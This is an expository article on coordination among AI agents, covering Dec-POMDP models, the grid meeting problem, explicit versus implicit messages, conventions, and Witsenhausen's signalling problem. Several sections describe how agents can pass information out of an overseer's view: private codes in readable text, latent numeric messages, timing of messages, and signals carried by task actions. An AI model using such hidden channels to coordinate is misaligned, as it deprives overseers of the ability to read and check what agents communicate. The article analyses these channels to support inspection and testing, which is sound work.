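# Coordination among AI agents through explicit, inspectable messages

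## Why agents with different information need to coordinate

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several decision-makers, such as robots or computer programs, to choose actions that fit together. It is hardest when the agents share a goal but each sees a different part of the world. In a standard small example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows which square it is on but cannot see the other, and its attempts to move sometimes fail. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use this example alongside larger problems of the same kind, in which rovers on Mars run separate experiments before they meet, or programs with access to different servers must give a user one good answer.

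Each robot can easily walk to a square, but the right square depends on where the other robot is and where it is going. The robots can report their positions to each other if they can talk. Otherwise, they have to rely on whatever they agreed before they set out.

### The model

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; journal version 2002) extends a model of one agent with imperfect sensors to several agents, each acting on its own observations. The table lists the parts of a Dec-POMDP, with the values that Bernstein, Amato and colleagues chose for a two-by-two grid in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014).

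| Part | Meaning | In the meeting problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every way the world can be | 16: four squares for each of two robots |
| Actions | What each agent can do at a step; the list of all the agents' choices is the joint action | Up, down, left, right or stay, so 25 joint actions |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | A move to an open square goes the intended way with probability 0.6; otherwise the robot goes another way or stays |
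| Shared reward | One number per step for the whole team | 1 when the robots share a square, 0 otherwise |
| Observations | What each agent senses after a step, and with what probability | Whether there is a wall to the left or right, which gives away the column but not the row |
| Horizon | How many steps the team acts for | No end, with later rewards counting for less |
| Start | The first state, or a distribution over first states | Robots in diagonally opposite corners |

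"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the joint action, not on what happened earlier. Because the robots share one reward, neither has an interest of its own or a reason to mislead the other.

The agents do not see the reward while they act, because it can reveal something about the state that their observations leave out (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*). In the meeting problem, for example, a robot that received a reward of 1 would know that the other robot was on its square.

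Researchers still use the example as a test. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) puts any number of robots on the same four squares and rewards them only when they are all together. With six robots, the problem has 4,096 states and 15,625 joint actions.

A robot's local history is all that it has observed, done and been told so far. A local policy is a rule that assigns an action to every local history the robot might have. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each agent. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, define the value of a joint policy π as the total reward that the team can expect from it over h steps:

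V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the joint action and R is the reward. The team wants the joint policy with the highest value. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) makes explicit that a local policy has no value by itself. "Go to the bottom-left corner and wait" is excellent if the other robot does the same, but useless if it waits at the top right. Even tiny problems have many policies to compare. With five actions and four observations, a robot that acts three times can have 21 observation histories (one before the first action, four before the second and sixteen before the third), so it has 5²¹ local policies, about 480 trillion.

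The robot does not know the state, but it can use its local history to work out a probability for each possible state. This probability distribution is its belief. Suppose robot 1 starts at the top left and robot 2 at the bottom right, both know this, and they have agreed to go to the bottom left and wait there. Each robot sees only its own square, and each move succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. After one step, robot 1 is at the bottom left. It assigns probability 0.6 to robot 2 being there too and 0.4 to robot 2 not having moved yet. Robot 1 can compute these probabilities only because it knows where robot 2 was trying to go.

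An agent acting alone needs only its belief, so it can update the belief after each observation and then forget the observation. This generally fails in a team, because robot 1 also has to estimate what robot 2 will do next, which depends on what robot 2 has seen. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* therefore has each agent reason with a distribution over the states and the other agents' policies. Robot 2 holds a different belief because it has a different history. The robots could compute a joint belief if they pooled their histories, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that neither robot can compute it while acting, since neither has the other's observations and actions.

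### Planning beforehand and planning on the spot

A team can do all its planning before it acts. In Oliehoek and colleagues' set-up, a central planner has the whole model, computes a joint policy and gives each agent its part to carry out. Goldman and Zilberstein defend this arrangement for cooperative teams, arguing that the limits on sharing information during a mission rarely apply beforehand. Central planning also ensures that the agents' actions agree, as when both robots head for the bottom left because they follow the same plan.

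Alternatively, each agent can plan for itself during execution, from its own local history. The agents may then fail to coordinate even if they know exactly the same things. For example, the two robots might start in opposite corners, with both knowing this and every move succeeding. The two remaining corners are equally good places to meet. Each robot works out a best joint action and carries out its own part. If they choose different corners, they end up in opposite corners again. Oliehoek and colleagues warn more generally of coordination errors in teams whose members all observe the full state.

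A shared rule for breaking ties prevents this failure, but it does not help robots whose different histories lead them to different beliefs and so, perhaps, to different views of which joint action is best. Each robot cannot build a complete model of the other, because the other is modelling it in turn, which creates an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The robots need action consistency, which means that all agents select the same joint action even though they plan separately, whereas central planning provides this consistency automatically.

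### What full communication would be worth

If every agent received every observation immediately, with no penalty for communicating, the robots would share one history. A planner could then treat them as a single agent that receives both observations and chooses both moves. This single-agent problem is called the multi-agent POMDP (MPOMDP), and the value of its best policy is the full-communication benchmark.

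No team of separate robots can beat a single agent that sees their pooled history, because the single agent can copy any joint policy the team might use. At each step, it splits the pooled history into the two robots' own histories, looks up what each local policy prescribes, and carries out both actions, so it earns the same expected reward. Its best policy is therefore at least as good as the team's best joint policy, and a penalty for sending messages can only lower what the team achieves. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015) is one of several works that use the single agent's value, called the MPOMDP value, as an upper bound.

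The gap between a silent team and the benchmark depends on the problem. In one case small enough to solve by hand, each robot starts on one of the four squares, chosen independently at random, every move succeeds, and the team scores 1 if the robots share a square after a single step. With full communication they always meet. If they start on the same square, both stay; from neighbouring squares, one moves; and from opposite corners, both move to the same third square. Without communication, their best strategy is to agree on a corner in advance, say the bottom left. Each robot can reach it from three of the four squares, so both arrive with probability 9/16. If both start at the top right, they can stay there together, which adds 1/16. The silent team therefore scores 0.625 on average, against a benchmark of 1. If only robot 1 can announce its square, the score rises to 0.75, because robot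 2 then knows where robot 1 is going and can get there from three of the four squares.

Published gaps between central and separate control need more care to interpret. In the version of the problem in the table, a central controller of both robots can reach a value of 7.129, while two robots that only ever try to move up score 2.8. The exact algorithm of Bernstein and colleagues got separate robots to 4.78 before it ran out of resources. The same researchers found better policies for separate robots with other methods, so some of the gap between 4.78 and 7.129 was due to the planner rather than the lack of communication.

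Agents can also share everything they observe and still not know the full state. Two robots that each sense only their column can pool what they sense and still not know either row. Oliehoek and colleagues prove an ordering of how well teams can perform with different information. The best team without communication comes lowest, followed by a team whose members learn each other's observations one step late, a team with full communication, and a controller that sees the state itself. Adjacent levels may be equal. The gap between delayed and full communication measures the loss from delay. In the one-step puzzle above, delay removes the whole benefit of communication because the report arrives after the move.

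### Coordinating through readable messages only

A designer may want a team to coordinate through messages that a person can read, for reasons that have little to do with the team's score. If robot 1 reports its square and proposes a meeting place, an engineer can check the report against the robot's actual position. If the meeting fails, the record helps to show whether a sensor was wrong, a message was wrong, or a correct message was ignored. It also gives evidence to whoever is accountable for the system. Human teammates need readable messages too, because they can't take part in a conversation they can't follow. But sending messages has drawbacks. Goldman and Zilberstein list bandwidth, the work of computing the messages, and the risk of revealing information to competitors. Messages also lose value when they are delayed, and readable ones help eavesdroppers as well as engineers. Given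 these drawbacks, constant communication may not be the best policy. The robots in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) work separately for some number of steps, and only then accept a penalty to exchange what they know.

The central question is whether a system can coordinate only through readable messages, what it loses by doing so, and what guarantees it has once each agent plans for itself. This question has three parts: whether the agents have another way to coordinate, whether a good policy would use it, and whether the team's success depends on the messages when it does coordinate.

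In the plain meeting problem, no information can pass without messages, because the robots cannot see each other and one robot's moves do not affect the other. They can still coordinate by fixing a meeting place in advance, which is the oldest method. Small changes to the problem give them other ways to coordinate without messages. Goldman and Zilberstein imagine sites that hold only one robot at a time, so that a robot standing on one learns where the other is not. They also imagine flashlights, which let one robot's action change what the other observes, and weather that both can see, so that the robots can agree to meet in one place if it is sunny and in another if it rains. Bernstein and colleagues give their agents a shared source of random numbers. The numbers carry no information about the agents' observations, but they let the agents match their choices. In their experiments, a larger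 shared source mostly raised the team's value.

Whether a good policy would use such a path depends on how much it could improve on messages alone. If messages carry no penalty and already bring the team up to the full-communication benchmark, no other path can improve the result. If messages are penalized, slow or narrow, signaling through the robots' movements without a penalty may increase reward, and a planner that optimizes only for reward will then use it. Sometimes the prior agreement makes messages redundant. In the earlier example, the robots start in opposite corners they both know, and their moves fail 40% of the time. The plan "Go to the bottom left and wait" is already as good as anything a central controller could do. When only one robot has arrived, the best joint action is for it to stay and for the other to keep trying, which the plan already has them do. They meet after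 about 2.1 steps on average, with or without messages.

Those robots could still exchange their coordinates at every step. The log would be accurate and readable, but the messages would not affect where they met. In trained teams, it is harder to tell by inspection whether such information affects the outcome. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined policies that two standard learning algorithms produced in 37 cooperative test scenarios. Agents needed memory of their local history to score well in only 43% of the scenarios. This result describes what those algorithms learned, not what the best policy would need, but it means that a high score on a problem with hidden information is weak evidence that the agents dealt with the hidden information.

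The same researchers also measured how much one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own past already predicts. Of three tasks they compared closely, the figure was highest in one where a speaker knows the goal and a listener can learn it only through a narrow message channel. It stayed low in another where the two agents had a much wider channel and goal information was available again at every step. The figure can be low even when messages affect the listener's actions, because once the listener has heard the goal, it is part of the listener's own past and the measure no longer counts it as the sender's contribution. A more direct test is to block or change the messages and see whether the agents still choose actions that fit together.

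## What counts as an explicit message

An engineer who wants to test whether a team still coordinates when its messages are blocked has to decide what counts as a message. A sentence sent by radio clearly does, but a nod, a glance, a pause or a moved crate is harder to classify, and researchers have classified such cases in incompatible ways.

### Competing definitions

Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, distinguish explicit from implicit communication by the sender's intention. Communication is explicit if the sender intends to share specific information, and implicit if an observer learns something from behaviour that the sender did not deliberately use to communicate. Neither requires words. A robot that nods in answer to a question communicates explicitly, but if a person works out from the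 robot's gaze what it is attending to, the communication is implicit.

They tested this with a humanoid robot called Leonardo. People taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For one group of nine people, Leonardo answered direct questions by nodding or shaking its head but showed little else. For the other nine, it also followed their pointing with its eyes and looked confused when it didn't understand. The second group finished in 101 seconds on average, compared with 175 for the first. People in the second group could see at once when the robot had missed a pointing gesture.

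The experiment also shows that intention is an awkward test for machines. The designers programmed the confused gesture and listed its purpose as communicating a problem to the human, but they removed it along with the implicit cues when they wanted a robot that communicated only explicitly. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, object that the test requires attributing human-like mental states to artificial agents.

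In Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of behavioural implicit communication, implicit communication can be deliberate. *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS*, which he wrote with Omicini, Ricci and colleagues, describes an agent performing an ordinary practical action partly so that another agent will see it and understand something from it. For example, one agent collects litter on its side of a road, knowing that a second agent is watching. The second concludes that this side is taken and cleans the other. *Behavioral implicit communication (BIC)*, by Castelfranchi, Pezzulo and Tummolini, uses "implicit" to mean non-conventional. In the litter example, the agents have no special gesture or code word for "I am cleaning here".

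This kind of communication needs an environment in which others can see the action or its traces, a partner that can interpret them, and an actor that can tell how the partner reacts. An animal fleeing a predator gives away its position, but it does not run in order to inform the predator, so on this theory it is not communicating. The goal need not be conscious. Omicini and colleagues also count simple agents as communicating if evolution, reinforcement learning or a designer selected their behaviour for its effect on what others know. Whether a trained agent's behaviour counts as communication therefore depends on why training favoured it, which is difficult to establish by watching the agent.

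It is easier to look at what carries the information. *Efficiency and Optimization of Explicit and Implicit Communication Schemes in Collaborative Robotics* takes this approach to a task in which two robots must work together to pull a stick out of the floor. Infrared signalling counts as explicit, and mechanical interaction and vision count as implicit. Grupen and colleagues follow De Greef and Nolfi (2010), in *Evolution of implicit and explicit communication in a group of mobile robots*, in studying implicit signals that come from an agent's physical position. In their game, two pursuers chase an evader. Without a message channel, pursuer 1 observes only the three positions:

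o₁ = [q₁, q₂, qₑ]

With a channel, it also receives a message that pursuer 2 chose to send at the previous step:

o₁ = [q₁, q₂, qₑ, m₂]

An engineer can find m₂ in the input and delete it without having to infer pursuer 2's goal. The pursuers could still get information from each other's movements. Marocco and Nolfi (2006) describe earlier robots that had only proximity sensors and no communication channel, but evolved a primitive form of communication through movement that helped them stay together.

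Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish three ways agents can share information. In direct communication, one agent sends another a message, such as an instruction to bring a tool to a certain place. In indirect communication, one agent's action affects what the other observes. In the third, both agents observe a feature of the world that neither can influence, such as the weather, and can coordinate without sending each other anything. Goldman and Zilberstein define such a feature as one whose probability stays the same whatever either agent does. They leave this third way out of their analysis because it can make the agents depend on each other in ways that their problem classes do not cover.

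How information is carried is the most practical test for deciding what to record or block, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. An explicit message is a symbol or text sent on a channel that exists for communication and has no other effect on the task. An implicit signal is information that one agent passes to another through the observable effects of a task action, whether or not it meant to. In tacit coordination, agents make matching choices because they reason similarly, with no information passed between them.

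### Four properties that can come apart

People who ask for explicit messages often have in mind something like a robot deciding to radio "I am at the bottom left" in plain English. That message uses a dedicated channel, has a meaning fixed in advance, results from a planned decision, and can be read by a third party. Each of these properties can occur without the other three.

| Property | A case that has only this property |
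|---|---|
| Dedicated channel | Two language models automatically pass each other internal numerical states at every step, which is known as latent communication. The numbers have no agreed meaning, and an outsider cannot read them. |
| Meaning fixed in advance | Two robots have privately agreed to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another place otherwise. Robot 2 happens to be at A. |
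| Planned decision to send | A robot finds its aisle blocked and drives back past its partner so that the partner will work out why. Only the partner knows which aisle the robot had entered. |
| Readability by a third party | A rover leaves wheel tracks on its way to a rock. Anyone who finds them can see where it went. |

The language-model case matters most to an overseer, because a team can use only explicit messages and still be unreadable. To be inspectable, a message must also be recorded, and a third party who knows the language must be able to read it without the key to a private code. Standard protocols only partly provide this. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two, MCP and A2A, as the beginnings of an infrastructure that would let agents from different systems work together. A protocol can standardise how agents exchange text, but the agents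 may still give an ordinary phrase a meaning that only they know.

### What a convention adds

The grounded meaning of an action or message is what it reveals through the rules of the world alone. A convention is a shared rule that gives it an additional meaning that anyone who does not know the rule would miss. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game in which grounded and conventional meaning are easy to separate.

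A pet is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Alice can see which it is, but Bob cannot. Alice can turn a light on, leave it off, end the game for a reward of 1, or remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, at a penalty of 5. Bob can then guess the animal or end the game for a reward of 0.5. The team gains 10 if he guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong.

Suppose the light comes on. Bob's belief that the pet is a cat follows from Bayes' rule:

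P(cat | on) = P(on | cat) × P(cat) / [P(on | cat) × P(cat) + P(on | dog) × P(dog)]

If Bob assumes that Alice picks one of her four actions at random, she turns the light on with probability 0.25 whichever animal she sees. His belief is then

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.5,

which is where it started. If they have agreed that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, it is

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

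The convention accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 1. Removing the barrier works without a convention, because even if Alice removed it at random, Bob would see the cat and know what it was.

The value of the light depends on whether Alice and Bob share a code. If Bob guesses correctly with probability p, the team's expected reward is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. With a shared code, he is always right and the team gets 10, compared with 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. If Bob has learned the opposite code, he is always wrong and the team loses 10. Using the light is better than removing the barrier only if Bob reads it correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

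Hu and colleagues give a general formula for a belief without conventions. An agent with local history τⁱ assigns each possible full history τ of the game the probability

B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ) ∏ₜ P(oₜ | τ) / Σ_τ′ P(τ′) ∏ₜ P(oₜ | τ′)

where oₜ is what the agent observed at step t. The agent keeps the histories that fit its observations and weights them by how likely they were to begin with. It draws no conclusion from the fact that its partner chose one action over another. Off-belief learning, their training method, can start from this belief to produce agents that do not rely on conventions.

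The light has no use except to communicate, so turning it on is an explicit message, but an onlooker who doesn't know the code learns nothing from it. Removing the barrier changes the physical situation, which gives Bob an implicit signal that any onlooker could also read. Requiring a team to use explicit messages can therefore make the team harder to understand. Goldman and Zilberstein make a similar distinction within indirect communication, where an action can convey only features of the state unless the agents' policy gives it further meaning.

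Many messages have both grounded and conventional meaning. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and the team has to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. A player can give a hint telling a partner which of the partner's cards are green. Only 1s are playable at the start, and three of the ten cards in each colour are 1s, so a card has a 0.3 probability of being playable both before and after the hint, ignoring the cards the partner can see. If the players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the probability rises to 1. The meaning "this card is green" is grounded because the rules do not allow false hints, while "play it" comes from the players' convention.

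An English sentence from a robot on a grid, such as "I am at the bottom left," gets its meaning from convention, so someone who knows no English can't read it. It is inspectable because the convention is public. Overseers who want readable messages therefore need agents to use conventions that outsiders know. They also have to check separately whether the messages are true, because the robot could send this sentence from anywhere on the grid.

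### Hard cases

Silence can inform a partner who expected a message. Suppose robot 1 has agreed to report a corridor if it is blocked, which happens one time in five, and robot 2 knows that robot 1 has checked. If the channel is reliable and the time for a report passes without one, robot 2's belief that the corridor is clear rises from 0.8 to 1. The silence has a conventional meaning, so it makes sense to count it as an explicit message. An inspector can read it only if the log includes both the reporting rule and the fact that no report was sent. Robot 1 could avoid this problem by sending "clear", but that would take more messages. Inaction in the task itself can also be a signal, but an implicit one. Hu and colleagues note that a Hanabi player who does *not* play a card that a partner has hinted is playable may be signalling that something else is more urgent. Extra messages would not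 remove this implicit signal.

The timing of a message can carry information that its text lacks. Two robots might agree that a position report means "wait for me" if sent immediately and "go on without me" if sent one step later. With four possible sending times, the delay can carry up to two bits beyond the text. Blocking the dedicated channel stops this information too, but an inspector who has the timestamps and doesn't know the robots' code sees only a late message. A delay can also be informative without a code, since a robot that reports its arrival late may have arrived late. A fixed sending schedule prevents the robots from choosing the delay.

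A choice between two equally true messages is harder to deal with. A Hanabi player can often point out a playable card by either its colour or its rank, and both hints are accurate. In tests by Hu and colleagues, agents that had learned to request a play by naming the rank averaged 22.81 points out of 25 with a partner trained in the same way, but 4.05 with a partner trained to use colours. The partners may have differed in other habits too, so the choice of hint might not explain the whole drop. Checking the hints for accuracy would have found no fault, because every hint was true. The messages were explicit, but part of their meaning was private. A rule that fixes which fact to report, or requires both, would remove the choice.

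Suppose a robot moves an obstacle that its partner will later find. Goldman and Zilberstein include such obstacles in a variant of the meeting problem, where a rover may need to clear its way. If the partner knows where the obstacle was and that nothing else could have moved it, it can infer from the new position that the first robot has been there. This is an implicit signal with grounded meaning. If the robots have also agreed that an obstacle pushed to the left means "meet in the north", the signal has a conventional meaning as well. Under Breazeal and colleagues' definition, whether the communication is explicit depends on the first robot's purpose. For Omicini and colleagues, whether it is communication at all depends on its purpose or function, and if it is, they call it stigmergy, communication through lasting traces of practical actions. An engineer looking for other ways the team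 could coordinate has to count the obstacle whatever the first robot's purpose was, because the partner can still use the information.

Finally, two agents may pick the same meeting place without any contact. In the earlier corner problem, the payoffs don't favour either free corner. But if one corner has a landmark, and each robot expects the other to notice it and reason in the same way, both may go there. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point. This kind of coordination is tacit, and it would still work if every message were blocked and every action hidden. Robots that agreed on a corner before setting out would also meet under those conditions, but they would be following a shared plan. Similarly, robots that use the earlier rule for choosing a meeting place by the weather are following a convention, but they would be coordinating tacitly if each independently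 reasoned its way to the same sheltered spot when it rained.

In some fields, the term "implicit coordination" covers teams that communicate a great deal. Research on human teams has studied it using the anticipation ratio, which Butchibabu (2016) describes as total communications divided by requests for communication. A high ratio means people send information before anyone asks for it. In epistemic planning, where agents reason about what the others know, the term means that agents reach a shared goal without negotiating a plan beforehand, though they may still make open announcements along the way.

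## When an action also carries information

A task action can inform a partner only if it changes what the partner observes. A good policy will signal this way only if doing so raises the team's reward. A designer who wants information to pass only through messages can therefore try to prevent actions from changing what partners observe, or to ensure that signaling through actions doesn't raise the reward.

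### Closing the path

In the plain meeting problem, nothing that robot 1 does affects what robot 2 senses. Two independence conditions guarantee this. Let s₁ and s₂ be the robots' squares. Transitions are independent when each robot's next square depends only on its own square and its own move:

P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

Observations are independent when what each robot senses depends only on its own new square and its own move:

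P(o₁, o₂ | s₁′, s₂′, a₁, a₂) = P₁(o₁ | s₁′, a₁) × P₂(o₂ | s₂′, a₂)

Multiplying these terms over all steps gives the probability of everything that happens to both robots. The terms for robot 2 contain neither robot 1's square nor its moves, so robot 1 can change its policy in any way without changing what robot 2 is likely to observe. If the starting squares are correlated, robot 2 can infer something about robot 1's square from its own, but robot 1's moves give it no further information.

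Neither condition is enough without the other. If robot 1 can block robot 2's way, robot 2 learns something when it bumps into an unexpected obstacle. If the robots never touch but can see each other at close range, robot 1 can signal by where it stands.

Even when both conditions hold, one agent can still pass information to another through the shared reward. In the meeting problem, the reward depends on both robots' squares. Suppose robot 2 waits in a corner and can see the team's reward after each step. Robot 1 could step onto that corner at step 5 to report that a corridor is clear, or at step 6 to report that it is blocked. Robot 2 would learn which from the step at which the reward arrived. This is impossible only if the agents see no reward during the task, as in the standard model, or if each sees only a part of the reward that its partner cannot affect.

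Few physical teams meet these conditions exactly. Robots that share a corridor, a battery or a load affect each other's transitions, as do programs that slow each other down on the same server.

### Removing the incentive

When a partner can see the effects of an agent's action, using the action as a signal is worthwhile only if it gives the partner information it lacks and can use. If agents share all their observations freely and immediately, there is no such information left to give. But if a report arrives one step late, an action whose effects the partner can see now may still be worth using as a signal.

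A weaker condition also removes the incentive. Information is partially nested if, whenever one agent's action can affect what a second agent observes, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it acted. Suppose a lead truck brakes and a following truck measures the gap between them. If the lead truck has already sent its sensor readings, the follower can use the lead truck's policy to work out how hard the lead truck braked. The follower then learns nothing more about those readings from the change in the gap. The follower need not send anything back if its driving does not affect what the lead truck observes, so partial nesting can require much less communication than full sharing.

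For teams with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, Ho and Chu established in 1972 that an affine policy is optimal when information is partially nested, as Zhu and Başar recount in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026). Each action is then a weighted sum of the agent's observations plus a constant, and the agents gain nothing from a more elaborate code.

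These conditions make signalling unprofitable but not impossible. Agents that lose nothing by signalling may still do it unless their training discourages it.

### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem in which information is not nested and the incentive to signal is strong. A cart starts on a line at a position x₀ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Two controllers each move it once, trying to bring it to 0.

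Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and moves the cart by u₁, to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. It pays for the move. Controller 2 sees only a noisy reading, y = x₁ + v, where v is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It moves the cart by u₂ without paying, so that the cart ends at x₂ = x₁ + u₂. The team wants to minimise the expected cost

J = E[ k²u₁² + x₂² ]

where k sets the price of controller 1's move. If controller 2 also knew x₀, controller 1 could do nothing, controller 2 could move the cart by −x₀, and the cost would be 0. That is the full-communication benchmark. Nesting fails because controller 1's move affects y, but y does not reveal x₀.

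Researchers usually compare strategies at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If controller 1 does nothing, controller 2's best estimate leaves an expected squared error of σ²/(σ² + 1) = 25/26, or about 0.962. If controller 1 brings the cart to 0 itself, the cost is k²σ² = 0.04 × 25 = 1. A linear strategy lies between the two. Controller 1 removes a fraction a of the starting position, which gives

J(a) = k²a²σ² + (1 − a)²σ² / [(1 − a)²σ² + 1]

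Zhu and Başar prove that the minimum is 0.96, which the team reaches when a is about 0.042 or 0.958. The best linear strategy therefore improves on leaving controller 1 idle by only 0.16%.

Witsenhausen's alternative is for controller 1 to use the cart as a signal. It moves the cart to +h if x₀ is positive and to −h if x₀ is negative. Controller 2 then has to tell only two positions apart. The average distance of the cart from 0 at the start is σ√(2/π), or about 3.99, so controller 1's expected cost is

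k² E[(h·sign(x₀) − x₀)²] = k²(h² − 2hσ√(2/π) + σ²)

With h = 5, this is 0.04 × (25 − 39.89 + 25), or about 0.404. Controller 2 misreads the position only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. The cart then ends 10 units from 0, which adds about 0.00003 to the expected cost. The total stays at about 0.404, less than half the cost of the best linear strategy. A slightly smaller h saves effort but leads to more misreadings, and Zhu and Başar give a cost of about 0.365 for the best h.

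Two positions still make some moves long. A cart that starts at 0.5 has to travel to 5, and one that starts at 12 has to come back to 5. With seven positions, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, controller 1 can send the cart to the nearest one and almost never has to move it more than about 3.4 units. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) estimates the cost of these positions, which come from an earlier search, at 0.16. The paper's own method produced a slightly different set with a cost of 0.1712. Both figures come from 600,000 random draws and an approximate numerical method, so the second decimal place of the lower figure is uncertain.

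| What controller 1 does | Expected cost at k = 0.2, σ = 5 |
|---|---|
| Moves the cart to 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear strategy | 0.960 |
| Moves the cart to +5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Moves it to the best pair of positions | 0.365 |
| Moves it to one of seven positions | About 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Nothing, but controller 2 also knows x₀ | 0 |

Nobody has proved what the lowest possible cost is. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) derives a lower bound and compares it with strategies that use evenly spaced positions. In its numerical results, those strategies cost at most eight times the bound for all values of k and σ.

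The seven positions work as a code. Controller 1 moves the cart to a position that controller 2 can recognise, even though a different move would bring the cart closer to 0. The reading y has some grounded meaning, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can estimate the cart's position from it. Controller 2's estimate is much better because it also knows, by convention, which seven positions controller 1 uses.

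Signalling does not always lower the cost. With k = 1 and σ = 1, Telsang and colleagues found a cost of 0.419 for the best linear strategy and 0.852 for a two-position strategy. Their method computed a strategy almost the same as the linear one. Grover and colleagues took k = 0.01 and σ = 500, where the best linear strategy has a cost close to 1 and a strategy of evenly spaced positions has a cost of 0.00089, over a thousand times less. Signalling helps most when controller 1 can move the cart at little cost and the starting position varies much more than the noise.

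### Adding a message channel

Signaling with the cart can help even when the controllers have a radio. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, attribute to the control theorist John Doyle the objection that the controllers should simply use a radio. If the channel is instant, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, controller 1 can send x₀ and has no reason to signal with the cart. But real channels have limited capacity, and Grover and Sahai report that for any finite capacity there are values of k and σ at which strategies that signal with the cart outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. In some cases, strategies that signal with the cart and ignore the radio do better than linear strategies that use it, because a linear message mostly repeats the coarse position of the cart, which controller 2 can already see.

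This comparison is with linear strategies, which may use the radio badly. A limit from information theory shows what any message could achieve if controller 1 left the cart alone. With a message of R bits, controller 2's expected squared error cannot fall below

[σ²/(σ² + 1)] × 2^(−2R)

To match a cost of 0.16 at k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the message would need at least 1.3 bits. To match 0.00089 at k = 0.01 and σ = 500, it would need at least 5.1 bits, and an actual code would probably need more. A message with enough bandwidth can therefore outperform signaling through the action, but how much is enough depends on how lightly the first controller's actions are penalized.

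Doyle also questioned the assumption of normal noise and average squared costs. Grover and Sahai answer with a version in which the noise never exceeds a known limit b. Controller 1 uses positions 2b apart, so it never moves the cart more than b, controller 2 never misreads the position, and the cost is at most k²b². For evenly distributed noise with variance 1, b is √3, and at k = 0.2 the cost is at most 0.12 however widely the starting position varies. Doyle's objection does hold if the designer judges a strategy by the worst possible ratio between its cost and the size of the disturbances. Linear strategies are then optimal, so the incentive to signal depends partly on how the designer scores the team.

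### A chain of controllers

With three controllers in a row, the middle one has to read a signal and pass it on in a single move. Zhu and Başar studied this case with the same k and σ. The first controller sees the state exactly, and each later one sees only a noisy reading of the state its predecessor left. They restricted the signalling controllers to linear strategies and searched numerically for the lowest cost.

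In the best strategy they found, the first controller shrinks the state and the second shrinks it further, at a total cost of about 0.901. The cost is 0.962 if neither signals and would be 0 if every controller inherited its predecessors' observations, so linear signalling closes only about 6% of the gap. In the two-controller problem, two well-chosen positions close 62% of the corresponding gap, and seven close more than 80%.

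The advantage of the three-controller strategy is also fragile. Among the linear strategies found, it was the best only when the variance of the starting state lay between about 21.9 and 28.2, and a small penalty on the intermediate states made another strategy better. Zhu and Başar prove that for any number of controllers, the benefit of linear signalling disappears as the starting variance grows. In the two-controller problem, signalling with separate positions gains most when that variance is large. A test that looks only for linear relations between the agents' actions and observations could therefore miss the most valuable signals.

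### What a bit costs in reward

Witsenhausen's controllers send one signal each, but an agent that acts many times can send a long message through its actions. Information theory gives the maximum rate. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) considers an agent that controls a Markov decision process and sees its full state at every step. A second agent sees the sequence of states but not the actions. The first agent's action is the input to a channel whose output is the next state.

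The capacity of this channel is the highest rate, in bits per step, at which the second agent can recover a message with a chance of error that approaches zero as the message gets longer. Wu and colleagues prove that it equals the largest possible value of I(X; S⁺ | S), which measures how much someone who knows the present state S learns about the action X by seeing the next state S⁺. A memoryless random policy, which picks each action with a probability that depends only on the present state, can attain this maximum.

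The policy that maximises the rate may earn little reward. To find the trade-off, let w(s, x) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action x, and let T(s′ | s, x) be the probability that state s′ follows. The capacity under the requirement that the average reward be at least V is

C(V) = max over w of Σ w(s, x) T(s′ | s, x) log₂[ T(s′ | s, x) / P(s′ | s) ]

subject to Σ w(s, x) r(s, x) ≥ V

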